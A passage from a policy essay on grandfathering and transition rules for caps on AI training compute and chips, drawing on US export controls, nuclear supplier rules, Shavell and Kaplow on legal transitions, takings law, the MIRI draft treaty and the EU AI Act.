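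On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The 2022 rule lets officials notify a single company that a product needs a license because of the risk that it will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They may do so orally if a written notice follows within two working days. Because there was no warning and no published rule, there was no time to rush shipments out before the restriction, and unfilled orders were not exempt. Nvidia reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus inventory and purchase commitments.

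Buyers had still ordered early. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Demand for DeepSeek's models was rising quickly at the time, so not all of those orders can be counted as stockpiling. But people had been discussing an H20 restriction for months, and a surprise letter does little to prevent stockpiling by buyers who already expect a restriction. The restriction also didn't last. The government began granting H20 licenses that summer, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for some chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

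Long notice gives opponents time to organize, as well as giving buyers time to stock up. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15 as the general date for compliance. In the four months before that date, companies and allied governments objected and a new administration took office. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

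### Data centers outside China

Chinese companies were not allowed to import certain chips, but renting them in other countries was generally lawful. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not subject to the export rules. Data center operators had relied on that position when they signed contracts with Chinese customers.

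Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data center's customer is a foreign subsidiary of such a company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined processing score of 12 million, about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several connected sites.

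The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text prepared for the Federal Register, makes the rule effective on publication, November 19, 2026. Press accounts gave different dates, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days. The 90 days apply only to data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the companies covered. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster reports a separate 30-day savings clause for certain goods already in transit.

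Chips already installed may stay where they are, but their use is now subject to conditions. A data center that had no such customers needs a license if it starts serving them above the threshold, even if it bought the chips years earlier. Existing rental contracts are not exempt for the rest of their term. An operator that signed a two-year contract in October 2026 has the same 90 days as one whose contract ends in March, unless the work falls under an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

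The rule uses the day of publication as the cut-off and gives existing services a 90-day grace period. A data center that takes on a large Chinese customer during those 90 days gets no grace period, so there is no reason to rush into new contracts. But a customer already renting 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the deadline. An AI agreement with a similar grace period would need to ban large training runs from the first day, while letting owners continue to serve users.

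Some owners may dispute whether their earlier conduct was lawful enough to qualify for an exemption. Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's statements about the legal status of past deployments as significant but contestable. A drafter can avoid that dispute by stating whether "existing" means everything in operation on the cut-off date or only what complied with the old rules.

An exemption can also have no fixed end date. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still needed licenses for advanced chips, but said that genuine data center operators acting within the rules did not have to stop using the chips they had. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) quotes this permission as lasting "until further notice". Such wording lets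 officials act quickly when circumstances change, but makes it hard for an owner to plan around the exemption or borrow against it.

### When the exemption covers an old agreement

American officials mostly tied their exemptions to goods whose location they could check. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear exports, exempted earlier agreements and contracts instead. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan didn't qualify. The group's guidelines exempted agreements and contracts drawn up by April 3, 1992. For governments that joined later, the guidelines exempted those drawn up before they joined.

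The Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to build two reactors for India at Kudankulam, but the project stalled when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia and India revived it with a supplementary agreement in 1998. Russia argued that the 1988 agreement still covered the reactors, while American officials regarded the 1998 agreement as a new deal. Russia went ahead, and the first reactor began commercial operation at the end of 2014, more than 22 years after the cut-off date. Russia waited until the group granted India a special waiver in 2008 before going ahead with further reactors.

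China joined the group in 2004, a few weeks after signing a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. That contract clearly fell within the exemption. Around 2010, China confirmed that it would also supply a third and a fourth, and argued that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States objected that China had not mentioned these reactors when it joined. The members never settled the matter, and both reactors were producing electricity by 2017. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and started building a fifth at Chashma.

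The disputes arose because a broad cooperation agreement can support any number of later projects. Similarly, a cloud company may have a framework contract under which it orders chips every quarter for years, and an exemption for "existing contracts" could cover all of those orders. The 2022 chip rule was narrower in how it treated foreign employees with access to certain less sensitive technology. They could keep receiving what they had lawfully received before, but anything beyond that scope needed a license. The equivalent for chips is to exempt the quantity delivered by the cut-off date and treat the rest of the contract as new.

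### Ways to prevent the rush

A *retroactive date* removes the benefit of buying after an announcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a device before January 1, 1967, a year and a half before the treaty opened for signature. An AI agreement could use the day on which negotiations were announced. A much earlier date would deny the exemption to many of today's chips, because most are new. If the stock doubles each year, a cut-off twelve months in the past excludes half of them, and if it triples, two-thirds.

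Owners will object that they bought those chips legally. A fair rule would not punish them for the purchase, and it could compensate them for chips they have to give up. If governments name the cut-off date in their first public statement, anyone who buys afterwards will know the risk.

An *interim freeze* stops new activity while the parties negotiate. For models, it would forbid starting or extending any run above the proposed cap. For chips, it could let factories keep producing but require new chips to go into monitored storage, which avoids shutting down plants over a treaty that may never be signed. The freeze should cover moving equipment as well as buying it, since the Soviet Union shifted large amounts of equipment east of the Urals, outside the area of a coming arms treaty, before signing it. It also needs an expiry date, or a party that prefers the freeze to the treaty can prolong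 the talks to keep it in place. The thirty-day emergency power that Scher and colleagues propose could be used to impose the freeze for the first month.

Short notice works best when officials have prepared for it. After the October 2022 rule, one company complained that the bureau had not seemed ready to explain it. Some provisions of the December 2024 controls applied on the first day, while industry had until December 31 to comply with most of the others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). For an AI cap, the definition of existing stock and the ban on large runs should apply immediately. Paperwork can be due later, because filing forms late doesn't give a company more computing power.

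*Purchase records* let inspectors enforce whichever date the parties choose. An owner claiming an exemption would submit serial numbers, invoices and delivery documents, and inspectors would compare them with the chip maker's records. The manufacturer's date matters most because a buyer and a dealer can agree on a false invoice. For models, the developer could deposit a hash of each checkpoint with an outside body on the cut-off date. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the string. The deposited hash would later prove that those exact weights existed on that day, without revealing them.

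The parties could then attach the resulting list to the agreement. A similar list would have prevented most of the argument over Pakistan's reactors. Some items that predate the cut-off will be missing at first. If inspectors treated every late entry as new, the owner of a forgotten rack of chips would have a reason to hide it, so the rule should admit late entries when the manufacturer's records confirm the date.

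## Choosing between keeping, phasing out and destroying

Once inspectors have a register and a cut-off date, they know which items are existing stock and which of those exceed the lowered cap. The drafter must then decide what owners have to do with the excess. That depends on how dangerous an item becomes if its owner keeps it, what replacing it would cost, whether anyone may need it again, and whether inspectors could enforce its removal. It also depends on how owners will act if they expect lenient treatment. Models and chips differ most in how their danger changes over time.

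### Why old models and old chips differ

Suppose training methods improve by a factor *g* each year, and regulators divide the cap by *g* each year to keep pace. In year 0, when the cap is *K*, a developer trains a model with *C* FLOP. By year *t*, a developer could train an equally able model with C/g^t FLOP, while the cap has fallen to K/g^t. Dividing one by the other gives the old model's position relative to the cap, measured by ability:

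(C/g^t) / (K/g^t) = C/K

The improvement cancels out. A model that was lawful in year 0 therefore remains as able as one that somebody could lawfully train today.

A chip's speed also stays the same, but each operation contributes more to a model's ability as methods improve. In year *t*, a chip that performs *s* operations a second can do what took

s × g^t

operations a second in year 0. The table applies both formulas, with threefold yearly progress, to the model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and to a cluster of 16 H100s.

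| Years after the start | FLOP needed to match the old model | Cap | Old model against the cap, by ability | Year-0 H100s needed to match the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 0.8 times | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 0.8 times | 48 |
| 2 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.8 times | 144 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 0.8 times | 432 |

More efficient training greatly increases what even a small cluster can do. A hundred H100s need 117 days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Two years later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 13 days if efficiency triples each year, or in about three days if it grows sixfold each year. Scher and colleagues expect some of this progress to happen before their treaty starts, so a run at their cap would by then produce a more capable model than the same run does today.

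When a cap is lowered only to keep pace with more efficient training methods, deleting an old model achieves little, because a competitor can lawfully train an equally capable one. Leaving old chips with their owners, however, can defeat the purpose of the lower cap unless inspectors monitor what the chips compute. If inspectors can do that, the chips can keep running permitted models.

### Where the difference breaks down

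The argument for keeping old models depends on regulators having measured progress correctly. If they divide the cap by six each year while methods improve only threefold, the old model is 3.2 times over the cap after two years, even when measured by ability, so nobody could legally train a model to match it. Exempting the old model would then give its owner a lasting advantage, and regulators might not notice for some time because estimates of progress are so uncertain.

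An old model can also improve. The model in the table began 20 percent below the cap, so an improvement equivalent to training it with 1.25 times the original computation would bring it to the cap. At threefold progress, that is less than two and a half months of ordinary improvement. The improvement could come from further training, which a rule can limit, or from software that lets the model search the web, write and run programs, or work longer on each question. A limit on training does not affect this software, because it is separate from the weights. Developers can connect the same software to newly trained models, which reduces the problem because the old model then gains no lead over them.

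The argument for keeping old models does not apply at all when regulators lower the cap because such models have proved dangerous.

### When an exemption is worth its cost

Lawyers and economists have studied the same choice for factories, buildings and taxes. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, considers a factory that installed a smoke scrubber to satisfy an earlier rule. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should obviously install it. The old factory would have to pay the full price of the new scrubber, but society would gain only the difference between the two devices. The regulator should exempt the old factory when

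cost of the new device + cost of fitting it − resale value of the old device − upkeep of the old device > reduction in expected harm

The table puts Shavell's worked numbers side by side. In every case the old device leaves a 7 percent risk of an accident.

| New device | Other costs or savings | Net cost of switching | Expected harm avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000, cuts the risk of a $700,000 accident to 5% | none | $20,000 | $14,000 | exempt |
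| $20,000, cuts the risk of a $700,000 accident to 5% | old device costs $9,000 to maintain | $11,000 | $14,000 | replace |
| $20,000, cuts the risk of a $700,000 accident to 5% | old device resells for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | replace |
| $22,000, cuts the risk of a $900,000 accident to 4% | none | $22,000 | $27,000 | replace |
| $22,000, cuts the risk of a $900,000 accident to 4% | fitting costs $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | exempt |
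| $22,000, cuts the risk of a $900,000 accident to 4% | fitting costs $1,000 during a renovation | $23,000 | $27,000 | replace |

If the cap keeps pace with progress, deleting an old model prevents almost no harm, so the test favors an exemption. The owner also loses less from deletion over time, because a replacement takes less computing time to train. After a few years, the choice therefore matters little. For example, a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours at 40 percent of maximum speed, and two years of threefold annual progress reduce that to about 6 million.

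Removing a chip prevents more harm as AI progress lets the chip do more. Suppose that removing a chip today would cost ten times the harm it prevents, and that this harm rises in proportion to what the chip can do. The harm would equal the cost after 2.1 years if what the chip can do triples each year, or after 1.3 years if it grows sixfold each year. Real harm would not rise so smoothly, and nobody knows the starting ratio. But if the harm grows steadily at any rate, it will eventually exceed the cost of removal, so an exemption for unmonitored chips needs an end date.

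Shavell finds a similar contrast in existing law. If a new zoning rule requires houses to be 50 feet from the road, moving a house that is 30 feet away would be very expensive and would mostly improve the view. Neither fact changes much over time, so a permanent exemption makes sense. An old power plant gets more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve, so its exemption should expire. An exempt model is like the house, and an exempt chip is like the power plant. Safety rules, such as a requirement to fence a hazard, often apply to old property too. A cap lowered because models proved dangerous is a safety rule of this kind.

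The argument for exemptions covers only lasting investments. A company can inspect a tank for leaks more often without writing off anything it has already paid for, so a stricter inspection rule should apply to both old and new tanks. An AI exemption should therefore let owners keep their existing weights or chips, but not excuse them from practices such as logging users, screening requests or admitting inspectors.

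The argument is also weaker when no rule applied before. If a factory has no scrubber, installing one brings the full benefit rather than an improvement on an older one, so only the expense of refitting an existing building can justify an exemption. For the same reason, owners have a weaker claim when a treaty first imposes a cap than when regulators later lower a cap those owners have obeyed.

### What owners do if they expect an exemption

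Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, took a much less favorable view of relief for people hurt by a change in the law. Kaplow argued that new laws are a risk to investors, as storms and falling prices are, and that markets usually handle such risks better than governments do. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of flood relief. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits while the government covers the losses from floods. Likewise, a company that expects an exemption for a product will invest too much in it, even if the company suspects that the product is harmful.

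Shavell replies that this criticism applies to rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause, but not to rules that require a specific precaution. A factory owner cannot choose a worse scrubber in the hope of an exemption, because the regulator chose the scrubber. A competent regulator also grants exemptions only where replacement would waste money.

AI caps are closer here to Kaplow's flood plain example than to Shavell's factory example, because a cap sets a maximum and leaves the owner to decide how much to buy or train below it. A company that expects to keep whatever it has can respond by buying more chips and training closer to the limit, as the rush before a cut-off date shows. Shavell does acknowledge that exemptions could affect choices that regulators don't control.

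Kaplow also distinguishes new information about an old danger from a change in circumstances. If regulators discover that a product was always harmful, the new rule should apply fully to existing producers, and perhaps even make them pay for past harm. If the product became harmful only because somebody later invented a technology it interferes with, a rule that starts when the harm starts is enough. The discovery that existing models are dangerous is new information, while algorithmic progress is a change in circumstances, because it makes chips more dangerous than they were when their owners bought them.

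Kaplow's case relies on owners being able to insure themselves or spread the risk among many investors. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, objects that insurance against new laws is largely unavailable, because one law causes losses to many customers at once. Masur and Nash, in the New York University Law Review, likewise found that private insurers could not price the risk. Shavell concludes that governments should soften legal changes. Softening helps a university laboratory or a small cloud company more than it helps Google or Microsoft, whose many shareholders already spread the loss. A drafter could give small owners longer deadlines, if this does not create another way to hide chips.

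When a government does give relief, Kaplow ranks the methods by how much of the harmful activity they allow. Compensation ranks first because the owner is paid and the activity stops. An exemption lets existing owners continue, and a general delay may let newcomers start as well. Kaplow also tends to prefer a partial reform now to a full reform later, because the first steps often bring the largest benefits. This preference is risky for chips, since removing 90 percent of a large stock may still leave enough for a dangerous training run.

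### Power plants that outlived the forecast

The United States has had an exemption with no end date in its air pollution law for almost half a century. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit program that in effect required scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust, on new coal boilers at power plants. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

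Lawmakers expected the exemption to end by itself in about 30 years, as boilers wore out. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 or so coal plants already more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. More than 40 percent of the coal boilers active when the law passed in 1977 were still running in 2018.

The published version of *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the exemption itself kept boilers in service longer. It compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, accounting for differences in boiler characteristics and state pollution rules. It found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimated the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year.

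Those figures imply a yearly retirement rate of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. If both rates stayed constant, 44 percent of boilers would survive 20 years without the exemption and 72 percent with it.

The same would probably happen with chips. Strict rules made new boilers expensive, which made it more profitable to keep old ones running. Owners of AI chips normally replace them as faster ones arrive, but a cap that restricts new chips would make exempt chips scarce and more valuable. Kaplow notes that an exemption can leave existing producers better off, since the new rule shuts out their competitors. The comparison has limits, because chips improve much faster than boilers, and a chip running a permitted model under inspection may do no harm. Still, lawmakers' forecast of when old equipment would disappear was wrong by decades, and a drafter can avoid relying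 on such a forecast by writing the retirement date into the rule.

The exemption also handled modifications poorly. A plant could lose its exempt status if a major modification significantly increased its emissions, but routine maintenance did not count, and companies and regulators fought in court for years over which work was routine. Shavell criticizes the emissions test because a renovation may be the cheapest time to install controls even if the renovation adds no pollution. If the test were based on spending instead, some owners would stop just below the threshold. For chips, the exemption could end at an event that inspectors already see, such as moving a cluster or replacing its network. The owner has to switch the machines off for this anyway, so adding monitoring equipment at the same time is cheap.

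### Fairness between leaders and followers

An exemption helps whoever already has the most, which can make other countries reluctant to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest test of whether an agreement can survive such an exemption. Its 1967 cut-off date lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, though it sets no numbers or deadline. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which also continued the five countries' special status.

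The bargain has lasted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) counts 190 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of which only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Finke also counts 95 signatories to a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Many countries evidently will accept an unequal rule if it also restrains their neighbors, but they have had little success in getting the countries it favors to give up their advantage.

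The United States would be in a similar position on AI, since Finke puts its models about seven months ahead of China's. But an exemption for models is much less unequal when the cap keeps pace with progress, because a Chinese developer could lawfully train a model as capable as the exempt American one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a country that had no bomb in 1967 can never lawfully acquire one.

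That reply does not work for chips. Exempting all existing chips while banning the addition of more would make the American lead of about seven to one over China permanent, and equal percentage cuts would also preserve that ratio. The reply also fails for a model that regulators consider too dangerous for anyone else to build, because letting its owner keep using it would repeat the nuclear bargain.

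In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of one plan for a US-Chinese agreement, Friedman argues that a deal preserving a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing, while one that helped China catch up would probably be unacceptable in Washington. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, and they suggest offering hesitant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

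A chip exemption that ends on a fixed date seems easier to defend to both sides than a permanent one, because the leader has time to adjust and the follower knows when the advantage will end. The treaty itself has to set the date, since a promise to negotiate later would be as weak as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Paying the owners

Governments can reduce resistance by paying owners for what they take away, and the law sometimes requires them to. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. No court has applied the clause to a cap on AI, but older cases suggest that whether the government owes compensation depends on what it does with the property.

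If officials take physical possession of chips, the owner has a strong claim to compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. The decision confirmed that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as well as land.

If officials leave the chips with the owner but restrict their use, courts normally apply the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. An owner who can still run permitted models would have a weaker claim than one whose chips must sit idle.

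A government may not have to compensate owners when it orders property destroyed because it endangers others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down ornamental cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards, without paying the owners for the value of the trees. A government could make the same argument about dangerous models, but it would have to defend its evidence of the danger.

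Model weights raise a separate issue because their value depends on secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law and gave notice. By analogy, publishing a schedule of future cuts could weaken the compensation claims of anyone who buys chips or trains models afterward.

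In Kaplow's economic analysis, paying owners for property the government takes has two conflicting effects. An owner who expects full payment may build where the government is likely to need the land for a road. But a duty to pay also protects people from a government that singles them out. Both concerns apply to AI. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a cap would fall mainly on a few easily identified owners. Those companies could also buy chips in the hope of selling them to the government.

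If the payment covered only chips that the owner held on the cut-off date, at their purchase price less depreciation, there would be little profit in buying chips to collect it. The payment would also give owners a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide. Buying half of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost around $310 billion at that year's price of about $31,000 per H100, before any deduction for age. A phase-out over several years would cost less, because owners would get some use from the chips first and the payment for each chip would fall as it aged.

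The fairest way to value a deleted model is by the cost of training an equally capable replacement with current methods, which is lower than what the developer originally spent. If the new cap forbids any replacement, the parties would have to value the lost business instead, and that figure would be much easier to dispute.

### If the cap may rise again

Regulators may learn that they lowered the cap too far, or researchers may find ways to make more capable models safe. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement. For AI, Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke envisions raising the cap gradually, and would let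 a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

Countries can replace the computing power of destroyed chips as long as the factories keep running. If they destroyed half of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, factories adding 20 to 40 million a year would need 7.5 to 15 months to replace it. Closing the factories would make the loss last much longer. Storing the chips instead avoids this loss at first, but after five years they would be far behind the newest designs.

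Weights are cheap to store and don't wear out. A developer who deletes them can train a replacement later if the cap permits it. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after five years, matching a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would take only about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the agreement also slows research on training methods, a replacement stays expensive and the developer loses more by deleting the weights. Even when a replacement is affordable, deletion would destroy evidence, because researchers studying why a model behaved dangerously need that model, and an equally able successor might behave differently.

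Anything easy to restore is also easy to misuse if the agreement collapses. A country that had stored its chips could restart them the day its four months' notice expired, while one that had destroyed them would first have to obtain new ones. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center took that long. An empty data center that still has its power supply and cooling would let a country restart sooner. Nobody can train a model there without chips, so destroying the building would be wasteful, but inspectors should keep it on the register and visit it.

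A middle course is to seal weights or chips, which means keeping them intact but unusable, in the custody of more than one party, so that no country can restart them alone. Sealing suits a model whose danger is still in dispute, but it is less suitable for a large stock of chips, which takes up space, loses value and would be tempting to seize in a crisis.

The table combines these considerations for each kind of item and each reason for lowering the cap.

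| Excess item | Cap lowered to keep pace with better methods | Cap lowered because existing models proved dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose developer controls every copy | Keep in use, with limits on further training; review if the cap fell faster than methods improved | Stop use at once; seal if the evidence is disputed, delete if the risk of theft outweighs the value of keeping it |
| Open-weight model | Keep in use, since its equals remain lawful | Remove public copies and forbid registered data centers to run it; full recall is impossible |
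| Chips that inspectors can monitor | Allow permitted work until a fixed retirement date | Ban large training runs and use of the dangerous models at once; bring the retirement date forward |
| Chips that inspectors cannot monitor | Move to a monitored site by a deadline, or destroy with payment | Destroy quickly, with payment where the law or the agreement requires it |
| Data center building | Keep for permitted computing, under inspection | Keep for permitted computing, with more frequent inspection while it stands empty |

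## Letting existing models stay in use under limits

Regulators who let an existing model stay in use still have to decide what its owner may do with it. The MIRI draft treaty would let people run existing models but tightly limit further training. The EU's AI Act lets companies keep selling models that were on the market before its rules began, and gives them extra time to comply. The Act is mainly useful as a guide to wording transition rules, because it does not cap anything.

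### Training limits in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but anyone may keep and run a model trained above this limit before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have already published the weights of many of the 50 to 100 models above the limit, so governments cannot stop people from using those models. Governments can still prevent large modifications, because those take many chips.

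That reason applies only to open-weight models. A company that holds every copy of a model could obey an order to stop running it, so the case for exempting closed models has to be that they are useful and do little harm. The draft treats both kinds alike. Article IV would not stop the developer of a closed model from publishing its weights after the treaty began. Once the weights were public, nobody could withdraw the exemption in practice. A drafter could make keeping the weights secret a condition for closed models to stay in use.

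Any further training of a pre-treaty model counts as post-training, which has a cap of 10^23 FLOP. Otherwise, a developer could take a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, train it with almost 10^24 more and stay under the general cap. The draft's definition of training covers every process that adjusts the weights, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Using lower-precision numbers doesn't reduce the count, because an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

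The post-training cap is the same for every model, so it restricts large models the most. It equals 2 percent of the roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model, but only about 0.1 percent of the computation used to train a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A post-training run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The developer must also estimate the computation in advance and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. The technical body can demand copies of the model during the run and pause it if worrying abilities appear. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report, but they can still do harm. Researchers have removed the safety training from open-weight models with far less computation, so the cap is better at limiting general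 ability than at preventing misuse.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that a data center running old models is not training new ones. Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so Article VII lets the technical body limit the speed of the links between them. Chips with slow links can still answer users, but large training runs become impractical with 2025 methods. Inspectors could also rerun some of the operator's declared work and compare the results. If these checks are inadequate, the owner must switch the chips off.

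The draft's testing rules don't cover a pre-treaty model that nobody has trained since, because Article XIII only lets the technical body test models that developers create through declared training or post-training. Yet Scher and colleagues recognize that a new way of prompting an old model could make it much better at a critical task. A drafter could require owners to submit each closed model for testing before the exemption starts and at regular intervals afterward. Inspectors could test open-weight models without the owner's help.

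The exemption also depends on membership. A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must help inspectors ensure that it will be unable to train or deploy systems above the thresholds, and it must hand over or disable its registered chip clusters. It would then lose most of its capacity to run the old models that members may keep using.

### When the limit falls again

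Suppose that one year after the treaty starts, the technical body cuts the training cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft has no transition rule for a later cut, so the result depends on its general wording.

| Situation on the day of the cut | What the wording implies |
|---|---|
| A finished model, trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP | It stays in use, and the post-training cap limits further training |
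| A run that has used 5 × 10^23 of a planned 8 × 10^23 FLOP | The developer must stop, unless the technical body lets the run resume |
| An approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP that has not started | The new cap forbids it |
| An existing model whose abilities prompted the cut | It stays in use unless another article applies |

The provision closest to covering the unfinished run requires a country that discovers a run above the thresholds to report it and halt it until the technical body approves. The developer might argue that the latest checkpoint is already a model and that continuing is post-training, which would allow another 10^23 FLOP. The draft doesn't settle whether that argument holds. It also defines a pre-treaty model by the date the treaty entered into force, which doesn't change when the cap is lowered. Each order lowering the cap should therefore set its own cut-off date and rules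 for unfinished runs.

The last row of the table describes the most serious problem. The head of the technical body can make emergency changes to the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must register and the boundaries of restricted research, but none of these is an order to stop running a particular model. The technical body could try to rely on Article I, which forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but that clause would be a poor fit for a model that helps people make weapons and contributes little to AI research. A drafter who wants the treaty to allow the suspension of an exempt model should write that power into it.

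The thirty-day limit on emergency changes also affects unfinished training runs. The United States and China can each veto an extension, so a developer who expects a veto can save a checkpoint, wait a month and resume. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. This would make it harder for one country to block a cut, but the majority could also outvote the United States or China on a rule that mainly affects that country's companies, and the outvoted country might then leave the treaty.

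### Transition dates in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", so its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that threshold as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

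These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can fine violators starting August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Companies replace models quickly, so they may withdraw some of the older ones before that deadline.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the dates for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The table's dates for marking output and for high-risk systems come from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

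| Existing item | On the market before | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | August 2, 2025 | Meet the duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Mark its output in a machine-readable way | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk system in a field such as hiring or education | December 2, 2027 | Meet the high-risk rules only after a significant design change | none, or August 2, 2030 if meant for public authorities |
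| High-risk system built into a regulated product | August 2, 2028 | Same as above | same as above |

Generative systems that reached the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to mark their output immediately. Content already in circulation is exempt, but the Commission recommends marking it where technically feasible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The amendment clarifies that if a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, other units of the same type and model are also exempt, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company could therefore sell one unit just before the deadline and thousands of exempt units afterward. An AI agreement could exempt models by type, since copies of the same weights are identical. But the same rule would not work for chips, because a single H100 bought before the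 deadline would exempt every H100 made later.

The Act counts a model as existing from the date it reached the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before then. A model that a company finished in July 2025 and released in September was therefore new under the Act. A release date is easy to prove, but it's a poor test for a training cap, because a company could train a model above the limit and use it only for its own research.

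The Commission also doesn't require providers to retrain a model from before August 2025, or make it unlearn data, if this can't be done retroactively or if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. Providers must disclose and justify any such case. A treaty could treat missing records of training computation the same way, by accepting an estimate if the owner explains how they made it.

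### What happens if the EU changes its threshold

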